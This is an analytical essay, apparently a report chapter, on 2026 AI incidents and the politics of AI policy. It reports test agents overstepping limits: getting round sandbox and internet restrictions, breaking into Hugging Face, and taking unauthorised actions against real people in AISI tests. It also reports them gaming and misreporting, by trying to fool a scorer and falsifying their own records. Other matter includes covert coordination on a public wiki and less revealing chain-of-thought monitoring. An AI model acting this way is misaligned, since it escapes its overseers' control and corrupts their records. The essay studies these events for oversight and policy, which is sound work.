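The break-in at Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI was testing on difficult computer-security tasks. OpenAI intended them to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw signs of this in late May. In early July, heavy use by the agents caused part of OpenAI's research system to fail. Security staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board. The leaders of that response did not know about the board or understand its importance, so they let the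 tests resume. Within days the agents set up a new one, and they later broke into Hugging Face.

In this case, a true warning did not get from one part of a company to another. Public debate about misinformation could hardly have affected that. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that its security systems also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the tests continued (Casar, 2026).

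OpenAI already had software that monitored many of its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, but had not applied it to these tests. The company calculates that the current version of the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to the agents. On 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company promptly announced the link on 21 July. Hugging Face had reported the break-in five days earlier but could not say who was responsible. For those five days, the public had a warning sign without a known cause, and the cause might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had kept quiet or never found the link.

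The first public account was also incomplete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Casar complained that these numbers were far higher than OpenAI's early statements had suggested.

The investigation also changed the explanation for what the agents did. In August, before the investigation was published, Casar (2026) had described Hugging Face as a company that might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have stopped them, but giving them an acceptable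 way to report that a task was impossible might have.

METR's findings also have limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, which left out the signs in May and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Three investigators spent six days at the company. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. Most were too long to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on AI to analyse them. The model they used was one of those involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records, although METR found only obvious cases.

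METR said that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions. It also credited OpenAI with handing over more records when the investigators pointed out gaps.

Few people dismissed the incident. An early Common Dreams report quoted a description of it as "a quintessential warning shot", and OpenAI later used the term "warning shot" too. Much of the disagreement was about the cause. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that many security experts thought basic precautions could have prevented many of these incidents. Others saw them as evidence that AI agents are becoming difficult to control.

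Both explanations have support. OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it gave them the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, which suggests that ordinary safeguards matter a lot. But a lack of safeguards would not explain why the agents tried to cheat. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that it was "a combination". People who accept only the security explanation may fix that one weakness and expect no more trouble.

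### The German wiki

While some of OpenAI's agents were using a message board inside the company, others were posting messages on DseWiki, a little-used German site about programming that anybody can edit. According to the researchers quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the agents had permission to read the internet but not to write on it, and they found a way around that limit. They used the wiki mainly to help one another with their task. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names.

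The first person known to have noticed the posts was a moderator of the wiki. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, the moderator cleaned them up as spam on 2 June, two weeks before the activity grew to about 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped on 22 June. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it stopped after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers inferred from this that employees had found the posts and shut the agents down.

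If the inference is right, about 11 weeks passed before OpenAI told the public. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) is less exact, reporting that company officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI did not say when it found out. Its long account of 26 August mentioned that agents sometimes left notes for each other in external systems, but did not mention the wiki.

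When Reuters was about to publish, OpenAI first said it could not comment on a report it had not seen. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* adds that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show the company the report, and that OpenAI denied its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, the company said it treated the Hugging Face and wiki cases differently because Hugging Face was a security incident that affected other organisations, while the wiki was an example of misalignment similar to behaviour it had already described.

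This distinction makes some sense, because the agents did far more damage at Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that European rules have the same gap. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious security breaches and serious harm, but a dormant wiki full of messages from agents does not clearly count as either. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report about the wiki but did not say when, so European officials may have known before the public did.

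Damage is still a poor test of whether an incident is worth reporting. The wiki showed that agents could communicate outside their developer's systems for weeks, and people could have learned that even if no one had been hacked. A rule that requires reports only after serious harm will miss the incidents people could learn from with the least harm.

Publicity in June might not have prevented the attack in July. The people who most needed the information worked at OpenAI, and some of them already had it. Outsiders might have asked whether other tests had the same problem, but they could not have stopped those tests directly. This supports the view that control depends mainly on what happens inside AI companies, although a reporting deadline might have made OpenAI's staff compare the two cases sooner.

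After the wiki story, volunteers went looking for more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a steady series of discoveries, and Fortune (2026) noted that outsiders, not the companies, were making them. Such searches can uncover real incidents but also produce false alarms. About half the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name on a site that anyone can edit. OpenAI's confirmation settled the matter for DseWiki, but outsiders will often be unable to settle it for other sites without the company's logs.

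Errors also entered the public record. Some descriptions called DseWiki the German Wikipedia, and TechSpot had to explain that it was not. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a database of AI incidents with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says the activity began in May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the same events to spring 2024. Anyone who used these summaries to measure how quickly AI incidents were increasing would count one incident twice, both times in the wrong year. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is more careful, saying that the agents were "apparently linked to OpenAI" and that the company disputed the word "hacking".

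On 16 September, OpenAI published six more cases of misalignment and a procedure for disclosing such cases. Fried and Sabin date the earliest to the previous October, 11 months before. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour the company had observed in the last six months, so OpenAI may have discovered the oldest ones long after they occurred.

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, had already asked the company for a full list of such incidents. In his letter (Blumenthal, 2026), he quoted an OpenAI employee who had told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Insiders had evidently become used to incidents that alarmed outsiders. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that the same thing had happened at NASA before the Challenger disaster, and called it the normalisation of deviance. Engineers saw damage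 to the seals on flight after flight, but because the shuttles came back safely, NASA came to regard the damage as acceptable.

### The UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident at about the same time, while measuring how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer on a software project became suspicious and rejected an agent's submission.

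The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. AISI published its findings a week later, and its report was unusually frank. AISI warned that the conditions were artificial and that the agents had not escaped from their test environment. It was uncertain whether the agents always knew they were dealing with real people. It also listed its own mistakes, such as badly written instructions in some runs and a lack of monitoring designed to catch this behaviour as it happened.

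As in the blackmail experiment, the models were in an artificial setting with a difficult task. But this time nobody had written a story that led them towards deception, and the people they tried to deceive were real. The result is therefore stronger evidence, even though the behaviour appeared in only 8% of runs, compared with 96% in the blackmail experiment.

AISI had advantages that OpenAI lacked. It has no products to sell, and finding dangerous behaviour is its job, so reporting an incident helps to show why it exists. It also learned about one short incident all at once, whereas OpenAI saw scattered signs over two months. Once OpenAI recognised the Hugging Face incident, it told the public in two days, while AISI took seven. OpenAI's long delays came before it recognised what had happened. In the case of the wiki, the delay also came from deciding that the incident was a kind the company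 did not have to announce.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. According to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought both cared more about beating each other than about acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan.

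Coxon's resignation did not reveal a new incident, so it is a different kind of evidence from a log or a test result. It should make a reasonable person more worried only if researchers are more likely to resign in this way when the danger is greater, so Coxon's motives matter. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, which counts against the suspicion that he was talking up Anthropic's technology to make money. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Hubinger's agreement makes Coxon's view somewhat more credible, because Hubinger knew the company's plans and criticised them while still working there.

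The post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why it spread when many similar warnings had not. Timing was probably part of the reason, because the wiki story had appeared four days earlier and people who read the post had just heard about agents evading their developers. The other episodes had given them far more facts about what AI systems were doing, yet a personal statement drew the larger audience. If society responds to warnings this way, whether it notices a danger may depend on somebody quitting at the right moment.

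### Whether warnings rouse a society

Some expect smaller AI incidents to come before a catastrophic one and frighten people into preventing it. They often point to past disasters that changed policy. In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators identified no deaths from it, but the US government overhauled its regulation of nuclear power. In 1996, a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Australia, and the country's governments agreed on strict national gun laws within two weeks.

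Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks it is a fantasy to expect that a harmful event would be enough to alert people to the danger of AI. If AI caused deaths in several hospitals, for example, each hospital might first report a different technical fault, and by the time investigators found the true cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped paying attention. Elmore argues that people recognise a warning only if they already have some idea what it would mean, so campaigners have to explain the danger beforehand. Others are more pessimistic still, because they think companies racing each other may believe a warning and carry on anyway.

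Political scientists call an event that suddenly draws attention to a problem a focusing event. Some of the best evidence on how such events affect laws comes from American mass shootings. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared states over 25 years and found that a mass shooting led legislators to introduce 15% more gun bills in that state over the following year. Each death in a mass shooting affected the number of bills about 66 times as much as a death in an ordinary gun homicide, and the effect grew with media coverage.

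The effect on the laws that passed was very different. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant increase in laws that tightened restrictions, even where Democrats were in control. The shootings prompted legislators to act, but many took the event as confirmation of what they already believed.

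This supports Elmore's claim that people's existing beliefs determine what they learn from a disaster. AI may not follow the same pattern. Americans had argued about guns for decades before these shootings, and the parties had firm positions. Opinions about AI are newer and less partisan, so an incident may have more room to change them. Port Arthur and Three Mile Island show that a shock can produce stricter rules, but a few famous successes are not enough to estimate how often this happens.

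The incidents of 2026 don't fully fit either view. Contrary to what Elmore feared, the public learned fairly quickly that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the developer itself called the attack a warning. But this depended on detailed records and a company willing to explain them. In Elmore's hospital example, there might be no relevant logs, and several companies could plausibly blame one another.

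Future warnings may also be harder to detect. OpenAI found in its own tests that the chain of thought in Astra, the model family it released in September, revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than in earlier models. One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this major warning "might be the last one we get". That is speculation, and agents continued to get caught afterwards. But warnings may not become steadily clearer as AI improves, because more capable systems may also be better at hiding what they do.

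A warning is more likely to lead to action if someone already has a response to propose. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates often prepare a solution first and then wait for a problem to attach it to. In his letter to OpenAI, for example, Blumenthal presented the company's failures as a reason to require the independent audits he had already proposed in a bill. Casar instead asked in his letter how often OpenAI's models had acted outside their limits in the past year, and how many of those cases the company had disclosed to anyone.

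## Manipulation of the debate over AI policy

After an incident puts AI on legislators' agendas, people with rival proposals compete for their support. Most of this competition is ordinary politics. Premise 2 covers only cases in which legislators reject a useful safeguard, or adopt a useless one, because somebody deceived them or their voters.

### What counts as manipulation

Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to influence people by falsifying or hiding something they need in order to judge for themselves. In a policy debate, that is usually a fact about the policy, the source of a message, or the number of people who really agree with it. This definition is close to the one in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), which treats hidden influence as the essential feature. Sunstein's *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) defines manipulation more broadly, as influence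 that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect, which would include most political advertising on television.

Lobbying, or trying to persuade officials directly, isn't manipulation when the lobbyist names the client and gives accurate evidence. Honest advocacy can be one-sided and emotional, and people who spread a false claim they believe are mistaken rather than manipulative. Someone who wants an audience to believe a claim whether or not it is true is manipulating them. Manipulation is therefore hard to prove, because outsiders can often check whether a claim is true but rarely whether its author believed it.

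Suppose an industry group runs an advertisement under its own name implying that a bill would fine small start-ups, when the bill exempts them. Viewers know the source and can discount the message, but they still don't know about the exemption. If the group does know, the advertisement is manipulation even though the group identified itself.

A company can manipulate an audience by secretly paying video creators to give an opinion they sincerely hold. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 creators like a policy, and a company pays those 50 to praise it every week. Their followers will think enthusiasm for the policy is more common than it is, because the company has hidden why they keep hearing the opinion. This can be legal in the United States. Creators must disclose payment for endorsing a commercial product, but in 2023 the Federal Election Commission declined to require the same of influencers paid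 for political posts.

Thousands of machine-written comments sent to a regulator under real names are harder to classify. The comments are fraudulent if the named people never agreed to them. If those people read and approved the comments, the campaign resembles a petition, and the use of a machine matters little. But even then, the campaign is manipulative if the organisers vary the wording to make officials think that thousands of people wrote their own comments.

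### Fake public comments

The best-documented case of fake comments is from 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The commission received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

A group funded by large broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules. Its contractors hired marketing firms to sign people up by offering rewards such as gift cards, but most of the firms instead copied names from old lists or made up people's consent. The attorney general did not find that the broadband companies knew about this fraud, but the companies had wanted to show widespread public support while hiding their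 own role. A 19-year-old student also used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

Ryan Singel of Stanford later examined about 800,000 comments that people seemed to have written themselves and found that 99.7% opposed repeal. The commission repealed the rules anyway, on a party-line vote. The fake comments probably didn't change any commissioner's mind, but they made a very lopsided response look evenly split.

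Investigators could spot these campaigns by their repeated wording, which AI can avoid. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. His comments made up more than half of those the government received, and people asked to tell them from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss then told officials what he had done and withdrew the comments.

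In a more recent case, reported by the *Los Angeles Times* in early 2026, Southern California's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments against proposed limits on gas heaters through a company that advertises AI-powered advocacy. When staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had written nothing, though that doesn't show how many of the other comments were false. The board rejected the proposal 7 to 5 in June 2025. The comments could have changed the result of such a close vote, but board members also had ordinary reasons to hesitate, such as the cost to households.

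### Disputed claims about SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

In June 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator argued in a public letter that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill then required developers to certify facts about their safety measures under penalty of perjury, so the claim had some basis. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest failure to predict misuse would not have been perjury. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, called the claim a misrepresentation.

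It is harder to show that the claim was manipulation. A founder who saw the word "perjury" could have been sincerely afraid, and no internal document has emerged in which an opponent of the bill admits that the claim was false. That excuse is weaker for people who kept repeating the claim after the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had explained the provision.

Both sides also commissioned polls that produced the answer they wanted. The AI Policy Institute, which supported the bill, told respondents that it would require safety tests and make developers liable if they failed to take appropriate precautions, and large majorities approved. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and found more opposition than support. Both groups released their polls under their own names, but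 a legislator who saw only one poll would have learned very little about what voters thought.

### Manufactured doubt

People who accuse AI companies of manufacturing doubt often compare them to tobacco and oil companies, whose intent is unusually well documented. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product", and in 2006 a US federal judge found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the harm of smoking. Supran and Oreskes (2017) found that about 80% of the internal ExxonMobil documents they examined acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, while 81% of the company's paid editorials in the *New York Times* expressed doubt.

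In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026), a British policy expert, argues that the leaders of AI companies need to describe AI as transformative to raise money, and then have to explain why governments shouldn't take charge of something so powerful. Mulgan lists seven ways they deal with this: they support ethics centres in place of laws, talk about extinction, describe AI in magical terms, call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, place allies in government, threaten to take their investment elsewhere, and block new public institutions.

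The AI executives Mulgan describes differ from tobacco companies, which denied a danger that was already killing their customers. He says the executives talk up a remote danger so that nobody deals with nearer ones. Several of the seven moves are also not manipulation. For example, a threat to move investment abroad may be a harmful use of power, but it works only if the government understands it. Calling for regulation in public while fighting it in private is the clearest example of manipulation, because it hides the company's real position.

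Mulgan reports that around 3,500 lobbyists work on AI in Washington and that the industry spent over $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show what the lobbyists said. Mulgan also writes that hundreds of commentators "have effectively been bought off", without naming any. To match the case against ExxonMobil, critics would need to find private statements by AI companies that contradict their public ones. The nearest equivalent so far is METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private estimates of its research speed, which found a much milder difference.

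### Paid influencers and campaign money

Both sides pay influencers, and this is better documented. Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, is a super PAC, an American group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. According to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), it created an offshoot called Build American AI to run policy advertisements, particularly in favor of federal rather than state rules.

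Build American AI also paid for posts that look like ordinary life. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes suggested scripts in which creators would talk about AI while cooking or looking after children, and say that the United States must stay ahead of China. Some creators refused. *WIRED* reported an offer of $5,000 per TikTok video.

Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* alleges that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote at least two dozen articles or other pages about AI. Most of the posts had no sponsorship disclosure. The evidence for payment is that the influencers' links passed through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators per click or sign-up. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious view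 of AI.

That is good evidence that Urban Legend was involved, but weaker evidence about who paid. One post named Build American AI as its sponsor. For most of the others, Model Republic infers the client from whose interests the article served. Model Republic is also tied to The Midas Project, a watchdog group that is a party to these disputes.

Groups that warn about extinction have recruited creators more openly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) described an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley whose members had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The British campaign group ControlAI got about 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, but 1.6 million from a single paid collaboration. It also sponsored an episode of the popular science show *SciShow*, though the show's co-creator,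 Hank Green, told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

Some of this content was exaggerated. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told the Berkeley audience that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment flopped at first. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the company's paper. There, models in an invented scenario could cancel an emergency alert and leave a fictional executive to die. Viewers would not have guessed from the new title that no real person was in danger. An industry advertisement that exaggerated this much would deserve the same criticism.

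The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that wants strict limits on advanced AI, runs the largest advertising campaign described here on this side of the debate. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "Who is making us anxious about AI", reports that FLI announced the campaign, Protect What's Human, in February with a budget of up to $8 million. It started in five states, with $1.2 million for North Carolina. A public relations firm recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make paid videos, even if they had few followers.

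The campaign resembles astroturfing because it selects people for looking like ordinary Americans. But the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the campaign on its website as its own project, so anyone who looks can find the sponsor. Whether it is astroturfing depends on whether viewers of each paid video learn about the payment. Huxiu also objects to FLI's use of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Garcia has spoken for herself in court and before Congress, so quoting her is honest advocacy. It would mislead people only if FLI used her son's death as evidence that AI might escape human control, which is a different danger.

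Totals for the two sides are hard to compare because the published figures measure different things.

| Money | Reported amount | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's funds | More than $140 million | The group's own claim, which includes pledges, according to Huxiu |
| Build American AI's payments to creators | $5,000 per video | *WIRED*'s reporting on the offers |
| FLI's Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million | FLI's announcement of a budget, according to Huxiu |
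| FLI's funding for digital media | $100,000 a month | A plan on FLI's application form, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards | $20 million | Anthropic's announcement in February 2026 |

Super PACs have to report what they receive and spend to the Federal Election Commission, but a pledge doesn't appear in those reports until the donor pays. Groups like Build American AI don't have to name their donors. Descriptions of the donors can also mislead. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* refers to super PACs backed by OpenAI, but OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had given no company money to the super PAC Leading the Future. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of that group's donors.

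### Whether the alarm of September 2026 was organised

On 5 September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder said that she had turned down a large fee from an agency that wanted her to warn viewers that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the agency would not name its client, but it had already specified which papers she should cite and that she should show fear.

If her account is accurate, this was attempted manipulation, since the video would have hidden its source and faked the emotion. But her word is the only evidence, and the client is unknown. Nothing connects the offer to FLI, ControlAI or anyone else who openly sponsors such videos.

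Three days later Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post that spread around the world, and some people concluded that someone had organised the alarm. Welborn (2026), in *Who’s Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, shared an editorial from the website Issues & Insights arguing that a sudden panic "can't be organic" because public relations professionals know there are no accidents. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, called the episode a "psyop" (psychological operation).

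Coxon told CNN that he had worked on the wording of his resignation post with friends and had asked people to help share it at first. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had advertised in June for someone to "build the amplifier network" for its message. But getting friends to edit and share a resignation letter doesn't deceive anyone about who wrote it. Nobody has shown that Coxon was paid to resign or that he made up his opinions. Huxiu, which is hostile to both camps, concluded that neither had proved its case.

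Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes a more detailed version of the charge, aimed at institutions. It describes a system in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear gives the evaluators more power. These are real conflicts of interest, and readers should know about them, but they don't show that the incidents were false. People outside that system noticed two of the incidents. Hugging Face found the break-in to its own systems, and a volunteer moderator was the first person known to notice the agents on the German wiki.

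The opposite accusation has similar weaknesses. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. The attacks rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, and many came from accounts linked to the White House, investors or industry-funded groups. However, Johnston picked the accounts because they promoted this message. Attacks would also rise suddenly if many people reacted independently to the same news. Johnston acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry. The analysis shows that people with a financial interest helped spread the backlash, but not that anyone directed it.

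Accusations of manipulation can themselves mislead. In July, the security company Alethea warned that foreign state media were exploiting American anger about data centres. ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026) warned that politicians would use such reports to dismiss residents' ordinary complaints about water and electricity. A complaint is no less true because a foreign account repeats it, so dismissing it on those grounds would work much like the liar's dividend, in which people dismiss a real recording as fake.

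### The view that alarm is the distortion

Critics of the alarm about AI disagree about who is behind it. *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) blames the AI industry, arguing that it has imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else. David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, instead blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. According to Fortune (2025), Sacks described public distrust of AI as the product of a $1 billion plot, citing research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt that traced funding for hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors.

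The theory that AI companies warn about the dangers of their products as a form of marketing has some merit, but at most it explains why some companies find the alarm useful. A company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, and *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) describes a commercial that seemed to do this. But frightening people is a risky way to sell software, since they may demand laws that restrict it. Other parts of the industry are also spending heavily to calm the same fears.

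Sacks's theory fits poorly with when Americans came to distrust AI and with what people fear about it. Weiss-Blatt may well be right that a few donors fund much of the movement, but to show that they created the distrust, Sacks would need to show that people adopted the movement's concerns. The Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that by September Americans had already soured on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

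Neither theory about motives settles whether the danger is real, so some critics dispute the claims themselves. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative probabilities and descriptions of machines as if they were people. They argue that this steers regulators away from present harms. Their literature search ended in September 2024, so the review doesn't cover the laboratory tests and real incidents of the following two years. Fortune (2026) quotes the journalists Taylor Lorenz and Ian Krietzberg, who complained that Coxon's post gave no specific examples of wrongdoing that anyone could correct. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the incident reports published in the same weeks.

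Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about catastrophic risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing.

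Reading about AI catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people became more convinced that AI could cause those harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, where people's ratings of how serious present harms would be fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In all three experiments, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

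The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another. Institutions may behave differently, because a legislative committee with limited time may have to choose between bias and extinction even if voters worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also acknowledges that extinction talk could distract people if it were very abstract and explicitly played down current harms. It doubts that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, which the release of ChatGPT explains more simply.

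Money from both camps may still do damage even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs about AI. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI and civil rights, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the money has polarised the field, so that policymakers now treat AI safety as a side to join or oppose. An official who thinks this way may ignore an accurate warning because of who delivered it.

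### Whether manipulation works

The claim about jail did not stop the legislature from passing SB 1047 by wide margins. By then Wiener had removed the perjury provision, so the claim no longer applied. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as its opponents wanted, but he gave a different reason, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security. He could have had unstated motives, but there is no evidence that a false belief about the bill was one of them. The claim's clearest effect may have been an amendment that made the bill more precise.

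The November 2026 midterm elections were a larger test of campaign money. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups opposed to regulation struggled to turn their spending into victories.

This counts against the idea that the industry can buy the outcome it wants. But it is weak evidence about whether the advertisements persuaded voters, because Democrats won almost everywhere, whatever the advertisements said about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. More than 30 measures to restrict data centres passed, but data centres are a separate issue from control of AI. Groups also choose whom to support, and if a group backs 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning anyway, about 18 will win even if its advertisements do nothing.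 A useful study would compare similar races with and without the spending.

Spending can also backfire. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was far from the favourite in his race for Congress. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had the early impression that the attack helped Bores by drawing attention to his campaign, but did not measure its effect on votes. Free publicity may also matter more than either side's budget. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public rose more in the week after Coxon's post than in the previous year.

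So far the evidence fits the earlier finding that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. A more serious possibility is that the money was meant mainly to buy access to legislators rather than to persuade the public. Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get more access by having a political group request meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the attendees were campaign donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them.

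Campaign spending can also intimidate politicians. In 2024 a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a candidate for the US Senate in California, on advertisements that hardly mentioned cryptocurrency. Other politicians could still see that the industry might spend against them if they opposed it. An AI group could intimidate politicians in the same way without changing any voter's opinion of AI, though its poor results in November make the threat less frightening.

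Politicians who are responding to threats or hoping for donations may vote against a safeguard even if they know it is useful. Better information would not help much in those cases, so the access objection removes part of the case for premise 2. But meetings can also influence what legislators believe. Kreps and Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 letters to American state legislators, some written by students and some by an AI model, and the replies suggested that the legislators could barely tell the difference. Officials who can't judge the public's views from their mail have more reason to rely on the people they meet.

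A misleading claim is also harder to correct when it is made in a private meeting than in an advertisement, because the people who could rebut it may never hear it. Y Combinator made its claim about jail in a public letter, so Wiener could answer it and change the bill.

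## AI systems as a source of what overseers believe

Officials, journalists and researchers increasingly learn about AI from AI systems as well as from lobbyists, letters and one another. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* cites an estimate that AI writes all or part of about 9% of US news articles. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on an AI model to read the agents' records. There are no good figures for how often officials rely on AI in similar ways.

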